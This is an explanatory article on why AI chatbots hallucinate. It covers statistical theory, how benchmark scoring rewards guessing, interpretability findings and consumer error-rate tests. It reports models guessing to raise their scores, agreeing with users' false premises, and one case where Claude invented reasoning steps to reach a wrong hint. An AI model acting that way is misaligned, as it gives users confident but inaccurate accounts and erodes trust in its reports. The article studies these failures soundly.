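A model can learn spelling because its patterns recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must get such arbitrary facts wrong at roughly the rate at which it meets facts that were missing from its training text. Cleaner data or a different model design doesn't remove the problem.

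Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. If a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are of people whose birthday comes up only once, then each of those 200 is about someone who doesn't appear in the other 999. The next mention therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

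If users then ask 1,000 birthday questions with the same mix of famous and obscure people, about 200 will concern people whose birthdays were not in the model's training data. A base model that names a date every time will get perhaps one of these right by luck, so its error rate is about 20%, even if it correctly reproduces every birthday it was trained on. The 200 people who appear once in the training data are used only to estimate how many questions will concern people missing from it, and the model may well get their birthdays right.

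The 20% is only an illustration with numbers this small, because the formal result subtracts a correction for sample size. At 1,000 mentions, the correction is so large that the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. At 100 million mentions with the same 20% share, the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than 20%, so the estimate is close to exact in large samples.

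The 2025 paper extended the theorem to questions and to training text that contains some "I don't know" answers. Adding more of these answers doesn't solve the problem, because people write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, whether or not the model has learned it.

Facts that appear many times are much safer. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, for example.

### Why citations are so easy to invent

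Legal citations follow a regular format, which a model learns thoroughly, but their details are arbitrary. For example, no pattern connects Miccosukee Tribe v. United States with page 1237 of volume 516. A model that hasn't learned the details of a citation can still fill in the format with likely names and numbers. This would explain why the fake Varghese ruling had a docket number and the names of three real judges.

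Rarity doesn't explain all invented references, however. The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), points out that published work is usually listed in many places, such as the author's web page and other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once, yet models often invent references. The paper suggests that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles.

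Letter counting is a clearer example of errors that occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 never correctly counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the information it needed. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which works for most tasks but makes counting letters difficult. Another DeepSeek model, R1, got the right answer by spelling the word out first, so a better method can eliminate this kind of error.

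The measurements of invented references suggest that both causes matter. GPT-4o invented a much larger share of its references on two less-studied mental disorders than on major depression, as one would expect from the theorem. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a review of research on AI hallucinations, mentions a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references on topics with a broad scientific consensus. But researchers have published so much about depression that rarity alone can hardly explain the references GPT-4o invented on it.

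In the Mata case, Schwartz asked for rulings that supported his argument, and there may have been few or none. If there were none, even a model with a perfect memory of American law would have had to answer that no such ruling existed.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After pre-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot through post-training, which includes teaching it to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Post-training reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because of how the industry scores models.

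Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but under its marking instructions a fairly helpful answer with invented facts could still score higher than "I don't know".

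Developers who choose between two versions of a model by their accuracy scores will tend to pick the one that guesses. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini in a factual quiz, but it also made far more errors.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.)

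| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

"I don't know" scores zero in both columns. With the penalty, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Some exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model could adjust its answers to the stakes. They would build penalties into the established benchmarks because hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about.

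Their experiment shows how the scoring can discourage a useful fix. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, abstaining in this way raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

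### How a familiar name can prevent an "I don't know"

The statistical argument doesn't consider how a model works internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and could then strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the answer changed.

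Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. Claude continued the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when they used it as a base model, but when they asked it the question as a chatbot, it replied that it could find no record of him. They found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the chatbot something. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress this default, and the model answers. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

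The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

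A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to, and can confuse the two. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this a "misfire", after which the model gives a plausible but untrue answer. Questions about obscure details of famous people, products or institutions may therefore be riskier than questions about ones the model doesn't recognise.

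These findings come from selected examples in one model released in 2024, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some results didn't fit. For example, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features in a small Google model, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, so the mechanism isn't unique to Claude.

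Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a related weakness in ten small and medium-sized open models. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, including some that nobody can answer, some about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some for which they had removed a necessary document. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of them. Parts of the network that favour answering tended to act early, and parts that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small add-on program that used these internal signals made the right decision about whether to answer 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did. So the models often answered even though they contained usable evidence that they should abstain.

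### How far the argument reaches

The theorem applies to base models, which few consumers use. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for these models. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It wouldn't be calibrated in the theorem's sense, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem doesn't show that ChatGPT or any other finished chatbot must hallucinate, though others have argued that hallucinations are inevitable in general.

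Even for base models, the guarantee weakens when there are few possible wrong answers. On a true-or-false question, V/E equals 1 and the main inequality guarantees nothing, though the researchers prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that one form of the 2023 result also guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out.

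The argument about grading applies directly to chatbots, but the evidence for it is less direct. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises scores under the usual rules. They don't measure how many of today's hallucinations those rules cause, which would require training one model with penalties for wrong answers and another without. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer even though most benchmarks give no credit for doing so, so developers can resist the incentive to reward guessing.

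Stating a penalty may also fail to change a model's behaviour enough. The four leading models in the Nature study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Smaller models did worse in the most detailed test of the idea. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions and found that the wording of the instruction affected how often they abstained much more than the stated threshold did. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the abstention rate with that line in place, and lowered it slightly without the line.

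Moon also trained one of the models to follow thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at the looser threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. It had not seen the 30% threshold in training, and training on more thresholds mostly fixed the problem. But when asked to keep the reply to a few words, both versions of the model answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%, nearly all of which they had declined without that request.

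This is evidence against the idea that a model will adjust its caution to any penalty a user or tester names. It is weaker evidence against the broader proposal to change the scores that developers compete on, because a developer could respond by training a model for one fixed level of caution or by adding a separate program that filters out doubtful answers. Moon tried such a filter, and it clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but a filter adjusted on one set of questions could fail on another.

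Companies may also be reluctant to make chatbots more cautious. According to *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in an essay for The Conversation that users would abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time. He also expects that measuring uncertainty would raise costs sharply. His 30% figure is an illustration, and the actual rate would depend on the questions and on whether the chatbot can look things up. But the commercial pressure he describes is real, and a new benchmark wouldn't remove it.

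### What web search fixes and what it adds

Web search can supply facts a model is missing, so a chatbot that finds a page with the right birthday doesn't have to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models with search. It does when the search finds nothing useful, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess, but it doesn't cover errors that come from the search results themselves.

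A wrong page can look like good evidence to a chatbot. If similar pages are right nine times out of ten, 90% confidence is reasonable, and even a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer gives the model no reason to abstain. The answer can then be well supported but false, as when Copilot repeated an old news story and said NATO had 30 members. To avoid this, a chatbot has to check the page's date and look for newer information. Weak sources can also cause errors, even when they are current. Reddit threads and dealers' marketing, which both turned up in the consumer tests, can be right, but a chatbot needs some way to give them less weight.

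Planted pages are harder to deal with. Agreement between several websites normally suggests that a claim is true, but a network such as Pravda can fake that agreement by publishing the same story on many sites. A forgery such as the Grosu report can also mislead a chatbot that gives more weight to well-known news brands.

In other cases the answer is wrong even though the page is right, because nothing forces the model's prediction to match the page. ChatGPT's source had the correct figures on extreme weather, but ChatGPT compared 25 disasters with the wrong total. When a page doesn't contain the answer, the model may supply one anyway, as the models in Nguyen and colleagues' test often did. In Stanford's study of same-day news, misreading was rare and most of the problems came from the search.

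A chatbot may also skip the search and answer from old training data, as probably happened with the voting answers that had no links.

### Mistakes in the question

A false premise in a question can mislead a chatbot whether or not it can search the web. When Which? asked a question that wrongly gave the ISA allowance as £25,000, ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the figure, although the correct one was easy to find.

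One possible cause is that post-training teaches models to please users. Developers often train chatbots on ratings from people, who may prefer answers that agree with them. Anthropic found a related tendency when it gave Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led to it. This is only indirect evidence, because a maths hint differs from a mistaken tax allowance.

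Lindsey and colleagues observed that the "can't answer" features are also active when the model questions a user's premise. If a familiar subject such as ISAs suppresses these features, the model may become less likely to correct the user as well as less likely to decline to answer, though the researchers did not test this.

Chatbots refuted most of the misleading claims about American elections, so they don't simply agree with everything. But the questions were about those claims, whereas the £25,000 was a detail in a question about something else, which probably made it easier to miss.

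### Matching the errors to their causes

The table matches errors from the tests with their most likely causes. Testers saw only the answers and the links, so some of the matches are informed guesses.

| Likely cause | Errors that fit | Would a penalty for wrong answers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about a rare or non-existent fact | The Varghese ruling, ChatGPT's non-existent savings product | Yes, if the model can tell that it has little to go on |
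| Familiar names, missing detail | The "Lexus TX350h", the wrong citation for the real Zicherman case | Yes, but the familiar name may make the model too confident |
| Old training data | The "2026 Cadillac XT6" | Only if the model allows for changes since its training |
| Outdated page | Copilot's 30 NATO members | Little, because the page seems to settle the question |
| Planted page | Igor Grosu's "flock of sheep" remark | Little, for the same reason |
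| Misread page | The 25 weather disasters, the Lexus GX's reliability score of 100 | Perhaps, if the model is less confident when it misreads |
| False premise accepted | The £25,000 ISA allowance | Only if graders count an uncorrected premise as an error |

None of these causes explains incomplete answers, the most common fault in the English answers about voting. Under the theorem, an answer is valid if it gives the right ID rule but leaves out the provisional ballot. It would also get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the main fact, with or without a penalty for errors.

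## Quizzes that separate wrong answers from "I don't know"

Penalising wrong answers works only if graders can tell them apart from abstentions. That is hard with a long answer, which may be partly right, partly wrong and partly non-committal. Short-answer quizzes ask for a single name, date or number, so almost every reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Unlike the tests of consumer products, these quizzes usually test the model without web search and measure what it has retained from training.

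### SimpleQA

OpenAI published SimpleQA, a quiz of 4,326 questions, in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human trainers wrote the questions. Each question, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), needed one indisputable answer that would not change. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed. To make the quiz difficult, the trainers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong.

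A reply that names the wrong person counts as wrong even if it adds "I am not totally sure". The table shows two models from the 2024 paper and two that Kalai and colleagues compared in 2025. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% | 56% |
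| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini got almost as many questions right as o4-mini but made about a third as many errors, mainly because it answered fewer questions. When it answered, it was still wrong more than half the time.

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI summarised each model's results in an F-score, which combines the share of all questions it got right with the share of its attempted answers that were right. GPT-4o scored 38 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35. The F-score still rewards guessing, because a guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o would therefore gain from a guess with only a 20% chance of being right. They acknowledge this and suggest subtracting points for errors instead.

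The researchers also asked models how confident they were, and the models consistently overstated their confidence. Asking the same question 100 times was more informative, because answers that came up more often were more likely to be right.

OpenAI itself estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faults. Some are ambiguous, such as those that ask for a distance without specifying whether by road or by air. In the Google paper *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) criticise the quiz for incorrect reference answers, repetitive questions and a skewed choice of topics. They reduced it to 1,000 questions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new version.

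### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a quiz with a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The company tested them on models from several developers to make sure they were hard enough. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

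The model's instructions say that answering "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then grades the reply. If the correct heating value of a type of coke is 24.8, "28.0" is wrong and "25" is only partially correct because it isn't precise enough.

A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a partial answer or abstention scores zero. The scaled total runs from −100 to 100. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

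A program that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but no real model came close to declining everything.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the quiz, defines it as follows:

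hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The formula leaves out right answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, even one that is outdated.

### Two invented models on 100 questions

Suppose Model A gets 50 questions right and 45 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40.

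| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 50% | 45% | A |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 45% | 15% | B |
| Wrong answers out of answers given | 45/95 = 47% | 15/60 = 25% | B |
| Hallucination rate | 45/50 = 90% | 15/55 = 27% | B |
| Net score | 50 − 45 = 5 | 45 − 15 = 30 | B |

Model A scores higher than Model B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a sixth of a point. With a larger penalty, Model B scores higher.

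Of Model A's answers, 47% are false, although a reader might take its hallucination rate to mean that 90% are. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and one abstention would also have a hallucination rate of 90%, but only 9% of its answers would be false. A program that always replied "I don't know" would be useless, even though its rate would be 0%.

### The scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the quiz with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones.

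Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it must have got about 12% of the questions wrong and abstained or given a partial answer on the other 9%. That works out to a hallucination rate of about 57%, although only about one in eight of its answers was wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Neither has a net score above 64, the third-place score, so neither can have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right, and both must have abstained or given partial answers on roughly a third or more. Someone who can easily look up missing answers might prefer them to Fable 5.2, unless they want as many right answers as possible. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines most questions, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%.

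### Do newer models know more or guess less?

The original version of the quiz is better for comparing generations of models because it ran from November 2025 until the autumn of 2026. The table shows four results. The shares of wrong answers and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
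| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Newer models answer more questions correctly. The highest accuracy was 39% when the benchmark launched. Gemini 3 Pro soon beat that by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis reported a record of 57% by April 2026, and by September it was 67%.

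Whether they guess less depends on the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. GPT-6 Astra led the original quiz in September with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

Two of Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. Fable 5.1 attempted 93% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so its net score was level with Fable 5's.

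A hallucination rate can rise even when errors fall. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, the rate rose from 49% to 73%, but the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 24%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, and that group shrinks as the model learns more. For example, a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 57%. If it learns the answer to one question it used to decline, the rate rises to 60%, although it still gives 12 wrong answers.

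Fable 5.2 appears to know more than Fable 5.1 and to make fewer errors. It got about 12% of the questions wrong on version 1.1 of the quiz, half the share that Fable 5.1 got wrong on the original quiz. The two quiz versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

Some of the progress since 2025 may come from how the test's questions were chosen and graded. The company chose the original questions partly because they were hard for models available in 2025, which puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones. It also changed the grading of several tests, including this one, in August 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly as a result. These effects are probably too small to explain a rise in accuracy from 39% to 67%.

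Developers now have a stronger reason to discourage guessing, because Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index penalises it to some extent. Accuracy on the quiz counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations for 5%.

### Google's FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google researchers, combines four tests, because a single quiz can't show how well a model uses a document or a search engine. In the first, the model answers factual questions from memory, and in the second it can use a search tool. The third measures whether its answer stays within a document it has been given, and the fourth uses questions about images.

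Google's own Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in December 2025, at 68.8%. The score combines four different tasks, so the missing 31 points are not a hallucination rate. The result is also weak evidence about the latest models, since Google has moved on to Gemini 4.

Google designed this test and also entered its own models, as it did with SimpleQA Verified. A company that designs a test may favour the abilities it has been working on, even without meaning to, and its developers may know the test better than their competitors do. It is some reassurance that Gemini 3 Pro also came first in an outside test, AA-Omniscience, in late 2025. But its net score was only 13, so it still gave many wrong answers.

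### Why a hard quiz does not predict everyday errors

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that archived copies of the launch announcement show a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later the same day. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance".

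Part of the gap between 2% and 51% may come from the unusual definition. Judging by its results, Astra got roughly a fifth of all the quiz questions wrong, which is much lower than 51%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions.

Quiz writers deliberately leave out easy questions, because a quiz that every model passes can't be used to rank them. But many everyday questions are about well-known facts. Suppose a model gets 1% of common questions wrong and 50% of obscure ones. If 95% of a user's questions were common and 5% were obscure, about 3.5% of the answers would be wrong. The error rate on a quiz of obscure questions would be 50%, which would be accurate for the quiz but a poor forecast for that user.

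Web search also affects scores. A consumer chatbot can look up who won an award in 2010, but models tested in AA-Omniscience can't. Kalai and colleagues mention that some models score close to 100% on SimpleQA, presumably with the help of search.

A quiz can also make a model look more reliable than it is in normal use. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and as part of longer requests. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where the fact appeared in the answer, and a run of wrong answers made another wrong answer more likely.

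Quizzes miss several kinds of failure that appeared in the consumer tests. SimpleQA only uses questions whose answers don't change over time, so it can't catch a chatbot that quotes last year's tax rate. Its questions are meant to be clear and complete, so a chatbot doesn't have to correct a false premise or ask which country the user lives in. One-word answers also can't show whether a chatbot would leave out an exception that someone needs to know to get a refund. AA-Omniscience tells the chatbot that "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer, which few people do when they ask a question.

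A model's tendency to guess in a quiz may therefore matter less in a consumer product that finds the right page. GPT-5.5, with web search on, gave the most accurate English answers in the ISD's voting test. The next version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a 92% hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, where it could not look anything up.

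## Why the tests give such different error rates

Headline figures from the main tests run from 7% to 86%. Differences between chatbots explain only part of that range, because each team chose its own questions and definition of failure.

| Test | Date | Products | Questions | What the figure counts | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Open audit | February 2025 | 5 chatbots | 50 health questions, many of them loaded | Advice that could plausibly mislead or harm a layperson | 50% |
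| EBU | May–June 2025 | 4 free chatbots | 30 news questions | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 chatbots | 10 false claims, three prompts each | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Which? | September 2025 | 6 AI tools | 40 everyday questions | Marks for five qualities, with no pass rule | 55 to 71 out of 100 |
| NewsBench | May 2026 | 4 chatbots | 3,136 prompts, mostly on news topics | Any verifiable factual error | 30% |
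| ISD | June 2026 | 6 models | 150 ordinary voting questions in English | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 12% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Summer 2026 | 6 chatbots | 30 questions about foreign propaganda | Failing to challenge the falsehood | 7% |
| Saturn | September 2026 | 17 current models | 121 money questions | Answers that lack any required element | 57% |
| Product.ai | September 2026 | Free and paid versions of 4 chatbots | 220 shopping questions | Questions that produced a repeatable factual conflict | 86% |
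| AA-Omniscience 1.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, without web search | 3,000 hard quiz questions | Wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right | 57% |

Saturn and Fable 5.2 both have a figure of 57%, but the two figures measure different things. Saturn's is the share of all answers that failed, whereas Fable 5.2 got only about 12% of its quiz questions wrong.

### One set of answers, three error rates

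De la Fuente and colleagues published a separate figure for each grade in the ISD's voting test, so anyone can change which grades count as a pass for the same 900 English answers.

| Answers that count as failures | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 6% |
| Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Anything short of accurate and complete | 29% |

All three rates are correct. The lowest is closest to what most people mean by "wrong", and the highest is the most useful to a voter who plans to act on an answer without checking it. The pass rule also affects comparisons, as the gap between Spanish and English answers is 6 points under the middle rule but 16 under the strictest.

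Some testers count omissions as errors. Money, a personal finance site, describes a test in which graders marked a ChatGPT answer about when to buy or sell an investment as "incorrect" because it did not discourage the user from trying to time the market. That warning was arguably the most important point, but someone who reads only the error rate will assume that such answers contained false statements.

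### Saturn's money test

Saturn used a stricter standard than any of these. According to Randall, an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn's staff asked each model 121 questions five times each, on subjects such as debt, pensions and inheritance tax, and assessed more than 10,000 answers.

This kind of rule is harsher on longer questions. If a good answer has eight required elements, and a chatbot gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 43% (0.9⁸) of such questions. The average pass rate in Saturn's test was also 43%, although the eight elements are only an illustration.

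Randall also reports why the answers failed. Multiplying each share by 57% gives a rough share of all answers.

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave outdated regulatory guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

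Omissions account for more than half of the failures, or about 32% of all answers. The remaining failures, about 25% of all answers, are probably closer to a factual error rate, though some of those labelled "other" may not involve a false statement. Invented rules appear in about one answer in 29. The calculation assumes that each failed answer has a single label. If answers that both missed a deadline and invented a rule were counted only as incomplete, the true share of answers with invented rules would be higher.

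Even a 3.5% error rate can do damage when the questions are about money. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes an answer that invented a rule allowing borrowers to stop repaying a student loan once they move abroad. In another answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 misinterpreted a pension tax rule, which could have cost a user £17,500.

Saturn sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, whose business could suffer if consumers trusted free chatbots. It also has a political argument to make. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) asks whether moving from "excessive regulation" to guardrails on language models would make advice available to more people. These interests could have encouraged a strict rule for counting failures and an alarming headline. However, Saturn's breakdown of the failures lets readers correct for much of the strictness.

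### Product.ai's 86%

The startup Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each, so every question received about 40 answers. For 86% of the questions, those answers produced a repeatable factual conflict, such as contradictory prices, old products presented as current, or "spec claims engines couldn't agree on". *Study* (Cawley, 2026), an article on the technology site Tech.co, misreported this result as AI models being wrong about shopping "86% of the time".

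If seven of the eight versions always gave the right price for a television and the eighth always gave last month's, the question would count as a conflict, even though only five of the 40 answers would be wrong. Testing more chatbots makes it more likely that one will disagree with the others. If each version had a 22% chance of repeatedly getting some detail of a question wrong, and their errors were independent, 86% of questions would produce a conflict. This is only an illustration, because chatbots often make the same mistakes. A conflict may also not involve an error, since two shops can charge different prices for the same product.

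Product.ai's other figures are more useful. The News International reports that 85% of the 913 prices the company could check matched the current listing. The other 15% were off by a median of $300, which is a serious error for anyone on a budget, though a shopper would normally notice it at the checkout. The rate of what Product.ai calls costly errors ranged from 14% for the paid version of Perplexity to 56% for the free version of Gemini. The company's business is checking product claims against evidence, so it too gains if shoppers doubt chatbots.

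### Typical, hard and adversarial questions

The EBU and Which? chose typical questions, while quiz writers prefer hard ones. NewsGuard and the BMJ Open researchers used adversarial questions, which are worded to draw out false claims or bad advice.

A test's error rate can depend heavily on how hard its questions are. In Saturn's test, models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation, and 88% of the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. With a different mix of easy and hard questions, Saturn could have reported almost any rate between those two with the same models and pass rule.

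Adversarial questions don't always produce more errors than typical ones. In the ISD test, the models did better on leading questions about fraud than on ordinary ones about voting rules.

The mix of true and false statements in a test also affects the error rate. SciTechDaily describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 hypotheses. In 2025 it was right 80% of the time, though a coin toss would be right about half the time. It identified only 16.4% of the false hypotheses as false, so it would have scored much lower on a set with more false ones.

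None of the tests in the table used a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so their error rates don't apply to chatbot use in general. Using real questions doesn't fully solve this. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) took 117 shopping questions from published logs of people's conversations with chatbots, but notes that those users were unusually interested in technology.

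### Does the app do better than the developer interface?

Companies often respond to a bad result by objecting that the tester used the developer interface instead of the consumer app. OpenAI and Google both said this to Full Fact, and Anthropic made a similar point about the voting test in October 2026. The companies seem to be implying that the app would have done better.

The best direct comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the developer interface than through the chatbot interface. Stanford researchers sent identical prompts through both, within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times for each question. The questions came from nine benchmarks on subjects such as science, mathematics and factual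 knowledge. ChatGPT's gap was about as large as the difference between two successive versions of its model, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the developer interface behave like the app by adding leaked versions of the hidden instructions and changing the settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. They also can't be sure that the app and the interface used exactly the same model, because the companies don't disclose which model each one uses.

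A test through the developer interface may slightly overstate a chatbot's accuracy. However, the Stanford team turned off web search for ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to use it, and most of the questions were multiple-choice or had a numerical answer. Their result therefore can't show how accurate a chatbot is when it looks up a voting deadline.

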